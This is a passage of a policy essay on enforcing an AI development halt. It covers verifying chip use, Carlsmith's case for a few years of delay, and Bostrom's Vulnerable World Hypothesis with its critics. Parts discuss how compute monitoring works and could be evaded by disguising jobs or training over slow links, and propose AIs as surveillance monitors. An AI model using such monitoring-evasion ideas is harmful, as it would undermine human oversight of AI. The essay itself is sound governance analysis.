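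Other critics count permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. They think a worldwide halt is unlikely to work, and that if it did, the government enforcing it would be too dangerous. These two points weaken each other somewhat, because a halt that never takes effect can't produce a world government. But a failed attempt could still leave its monitoring system behind, and a government already undermining its courts and elections might use that system.

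### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

The MIRI draft borrows heavily from nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully. Some critics who accept export controls and customer checks think the comparison fails. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track it without learning what anyone does with the electricity. An AI chip can itself be used for many purposes, so the critics argue that an inspector has to look at the workload to learn whether the chip is training a banned model or doing something harmless. They say no known method identifies dangerous workloads while keeping the rest private.

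That claim is too strong for large training runs. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Chips connected by slow cables can therefore run models but can't do large-scale training, and an inspector can check the cables without reading anyone's files. The workload classifiers that Ansari described don't need to read files either, but they haven't been tested against customers who disguise their jobs.

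These methods aren't ready to replace inspectors. Scher and colleagues expected secure on-chip monitoring to need another two to five years of development, then more time to reach the chips in use. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access, or operators would have to switch the chips off. The slow-cable method would also fail if somebody learned to train large models over slow connections. The draft also restricts research into that kind of training, so the privacy of chip users would depend partly on limiting what researchers may study.

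The critics have a stronger case about permitted uses. The developer of a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to give inspectors supervised access to all of its code and data, which could include medical or banking records.

Running a finished model raises a harder problem, because once models can do dangerous work themselves, such as improving AI, an inspector has to know what people are asking them to do. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously require such controls, but models have improved a great deal since then. A government that halted late might therefore have to start with the intrusive checks that critics fear, which gives advocates a decent argument for halting early.

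### A few years or a few decades

Carlsmith, who thinks governments should prepare to restrain AI, worries much less about domestic regulation than about international enforcement. An AI regulator could work like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any, while manufacturers still compete.

A neutral body could not easily judge whether rival powers' AI systems are safe. To assess an American system, an international agency would need to see how it worked, and the US government would assume that the secrets would reach China. One way out is to merge everyone's research into a single project, and another is to let one coalition impose the rules on the rest, but both concentrate power. MIRI's treaty mostly avoids the problem because very little would be approved under it, but Carlsmith thinks a regime needs some way to allow safe development to resume.

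He also doubts that a halt could last for decades. He thinks compute controls might hold for at least a few years, even if some research continued in secret. But to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research, governments would need a surveillance system that he finds much scarier than anything chip controls require.

Delaying frontier AI by a few years may be worthwhile. Carlsmith uses rough background risks of 0.75% a year for an individual's death and 0.1% a year for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. The controls would also need to widen least in the early years.

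Carlsmith's other reply to the critics is that unrestrained AI development also concentrates power, in companies as well as governments. A halt might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger, but he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless someone renews it. The MIRI draft has no sunset clause. An argument against adding one is that a government that knew when the controls would end could spend the last few years preparing to race.

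## Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the case for standing surveillance powers

Chip rules and an enforced halt both rely on a bottleneck, the scarce and expensive hardware that a government can control to limit AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked what governments could do about a dangerous technology that has no bottleneck. He concluded that they might need the ability to watch everyone. His argument gives a reason to want the surveillance power that critics of chip controls fear ending up with.

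### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one more through luck than wise policy.

Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Szilard could not keep the secret for long, because other physicists would find it. A government could close every physics department, but some of the banned researchers would guess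 the reason and talk. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city without coordinating.

The Vulnerable World Hypothesis generalizes from this case. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that 15% share.

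The default condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

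Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Why the usual remedies run out

The more damage a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still count as a black ball. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

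Threats of punishment don't work on people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Censoring dangerous knowledge only delays its spread, since somebody else will rediscover it. Restricting materials works well when they are scarce but fails when they are already widely available. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom favors having governments slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this only delays the danger if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

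Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would prevent disaster in only about 5–10% of cases. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one attacker, a thousand or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2). If the plausible range covers three to six orders, that is about 5–10% of the range.

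The remaining option is to catch people before they act. Every country would have to do this, because an attacker could work from any country that refused. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with strong global governance.

Other vulnerabilities call for different remedies. If a new weapon rewarded whichever state struck first, the danger would come from governments, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could make it worse. He puts a race to build superintelligent AI in this group, since a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose to a more reckless rival. His case for watching everyone is therefore mainly about cheap weapons such as engineered pathogens, and is much weaker when applied to a few companies with enormous data centers.

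### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer," who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways a state could use the system.

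Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's population, that would be nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

The saving is a problem for the argument, though. As Bostrom says, the hypothesis justifies suppressing only acts that almost everyone abhors. But the system pays for itself only if the police also use it against ordinary crime, so a finance ministry would want to widen its use from the first day.

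### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He says this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he explicitly offers no verdict on the overall balance. Futurism overstated his position when it reported, in *Big Brother*, that he had argued mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. Bostrom also lists serious drawbacks. Despots could use the system to put down rebellions, people who knew they were on record might become bland and guarded, and a captured world government might end political progress for good.

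The practical steps Bostrom suggests are modest, and most concern biotechnology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, tighten know-your-customer rules for suppliers, and expand background checks in certain labs. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine. These measures resemble the narrower chip rules, and he thinks they are a prudent place to start.

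A critic can still find a slippery slope in Bostrom's argument. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios, perhaps temporarily, and that fundamental changes in policing or global governance "may be the only way" to get general protection. In the policy summary at the top of the paper, he writes more bluntly that a general capacity to handle cheap weapons of mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance." Some readers wrongly concluded that he recommends the Panopticon, and his wording made that mistake easy to make.

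### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom thinks a society might slide into near-total surveillance without any great shock, because collecting data keeps getting cheaper and more convenient. Advertisers want more data collected, and so do people outraged by child abuse or small terrorist attacks. Eventually "just one more turn of the screw" would produce the Panopticon. This is Volokh's cost-lowering route, with companies paying for most of the cameras.

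Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, rather than waiting until a real black ball appears. He argues that a reliable system would take many years to build, while there might be only days or hours of warning. For example, a blogger could explain how to turn last week's journal article into a weapon.

Bostrom quotes the best objection to creating standing surveillance powers, from Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, Sanchez wrote, the system "would be difficult to dismantle" and would be too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building such a system creates a risk even if nobody intends to misuse it.

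His first answer is to design the system to be hard to abuse. Several independent parties would have to give permission before it could operate, and officials would see only the information needed for each decision. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make a system both effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse. He doesn't say how likely this is, and he adds in a note that even a well-run system might inspire copies elsewhere without the same safeguards.

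The other answer is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. CNAS defended export controls in the same way, by asking what would happen without them. But a system built in calm times would still exist during a panic. Bostrom himself predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The independent parties would face that same public and might all approve such measures, so the safeguards would work best against a lone official who wanted to abuse the system in an ordinary year.

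### Would a surveillance state reduce the risk?

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), argued that the Panopticon would fail even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered, because a state that can reduce risk may choose not to. Governments could already tax carbon and stop subsidizing wasteful farming, but most don't, because small, organized groups benefit from the current policies. A world state would face the same pressures with fewer checks.

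A government running such surveillance would also have reasons to create danger. To stay in power, it would want nuclear weapons and a monopoly on advanced technology, and it might suppress inventions that could shift the balance of power. Tabarrok adds that giving an AI access to most of what humans see and hear, and the ability to call in armed police, would itself be a serious AI risk. States have also come closest to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom describes. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's.

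His alternative is protective technology. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered pathogen without surveillance of labs. He argues that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster progress in all fields shortens the time between the invention and its antidote.

Commenters replied that Tabarrok had mistaken analysis for advocacy. He had written as if giving the hypothesis even a small chance of being true required surveilling everyone on earth, whereas the passage he relied on is about a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was sloppy, but pointed to the policy summary and maintained that surveillance would probably do more harm than good even in that case.

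They also said he had assumed away the hard case, because a weapon that masks and vaccines could stop in time would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. Even after a vaccine is invented, it has to reach people everywhere, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, makes the related point that relying on defense in a world where many people have advanced AI would require defenses that work against every weapon of mass destruction.

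The commenters are right about protective technology, but Tabarrok's point about motives still holds. Bostrom's safeguards are meant to stop officials from misusing the system, but they do little to make officials use it well. One commenter suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this works only if the powers can be reliably taken back, and nobody in the exchange described how to do that.

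The two sides disagree less about first steps than they appear to. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good, though he doubts that governments would regulate them precisely.

### Could surveillance create the people it is meant to catch?

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, treats totalitarianism as a cause of the danger. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2025 reply in the same journal as Bostrom's paper, he argues that oppression radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and years later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

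If he is right, more surveillance could create more people who want to destroy society, and their existence would then justify still more surveillance. Ćirković therefore wants governments to prioritize limiting totalitarianism, for safety as well as liberty, and to work on deradicalization.

The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is a novel, and he gives no estimate of how many people become would-be mass murderers because of oppression. The effect would also be limited under Bostrom's arithmetic. If halving the residual prevents disaster in only 5–10% of cases, doubling it would cause disaster in only about another 5–10%. A defender of the Panopticon should still count that added risk.

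Ćirković's other proposal is to map the possible technologies in advance and find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good map would let governments restrict a few lines of research and leave everyone else alone. But it could also show people which dangerous technologies to build. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, warns that just naming a dangerous technology can help bring it about, and he thinks early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

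Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework. In a note, he concedes that something like the Panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, shares the fear of oppressive surveillance and suspects there are other ways to avoid catastrophe. But he thinks people should at least ask whether surveillance could be designed to enhance liberty. Such a system, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance," would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's, using mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers it as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built the AI.

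He is hopeful partly because existing data collection has done less harm than he would have predicted. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen. Yet serious abuses by Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem surprisingly rare to him, though he doesn't claim to know why.

This is decent evidence against the idea that collecting data leads quickly to tyranny. It is less relevant to the Panopticon, which would be compulsory and backed by police. Apple can't arrest anyone, and its customers can buy another phone. The United States also had a fairly stable democratic government for most of the period Nielsen describes.

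Nielsen also observes that the builders of most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has tried. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AIs as monitors and wiping their memories. This could keep officials from browsing through people's private lives, but whoever decided what counted as a threat would still have a great deal of power.

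### How likely is a black ball?

If the hypothesis is true in its strong form, Bostrom's argument is hard to rebut. When a weapon is cheap, no defense against it works, and some people can't be deterred from using it, somebody has to stop them before they act. Tabarrok could still object that a state might fail to stop them, but the other remedies would already have failed.

Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis covers all future technologies, so no ordinary test can settle it. The absence of a black ball so far is only weak evidence that none exists. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to worry until they learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a hot spark, and then one of them could set the whole surface alight. He hasn't done the detailed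 calculations for this example. Nuclear weapons were a surprise of the same kind.

Whether a standing surveillance system is worth building depends heavily on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance this century of a weapon that only pervasive surveillance could stop, and that a standing system would stop it half the time. The system then has a 5% chance of preventing devastation. If it also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of lasting totalitarian rule, and the two outcomes are equally bad, it is worth building, leaving aside its everyday drawbacks. If the chance of the weapon is only 2%, the system's chance of preventing devastation falls to 1%, and it is not worth building.

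Global tyranny may also be worse than devastation. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well below extinction, and a civilization that lost 15% of its people could recover, while a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end. Someone who considers tyranny twice as bad as devastation would reject the system even at the 10% figure, because the 3 points of added tyranny risk would count as 6.
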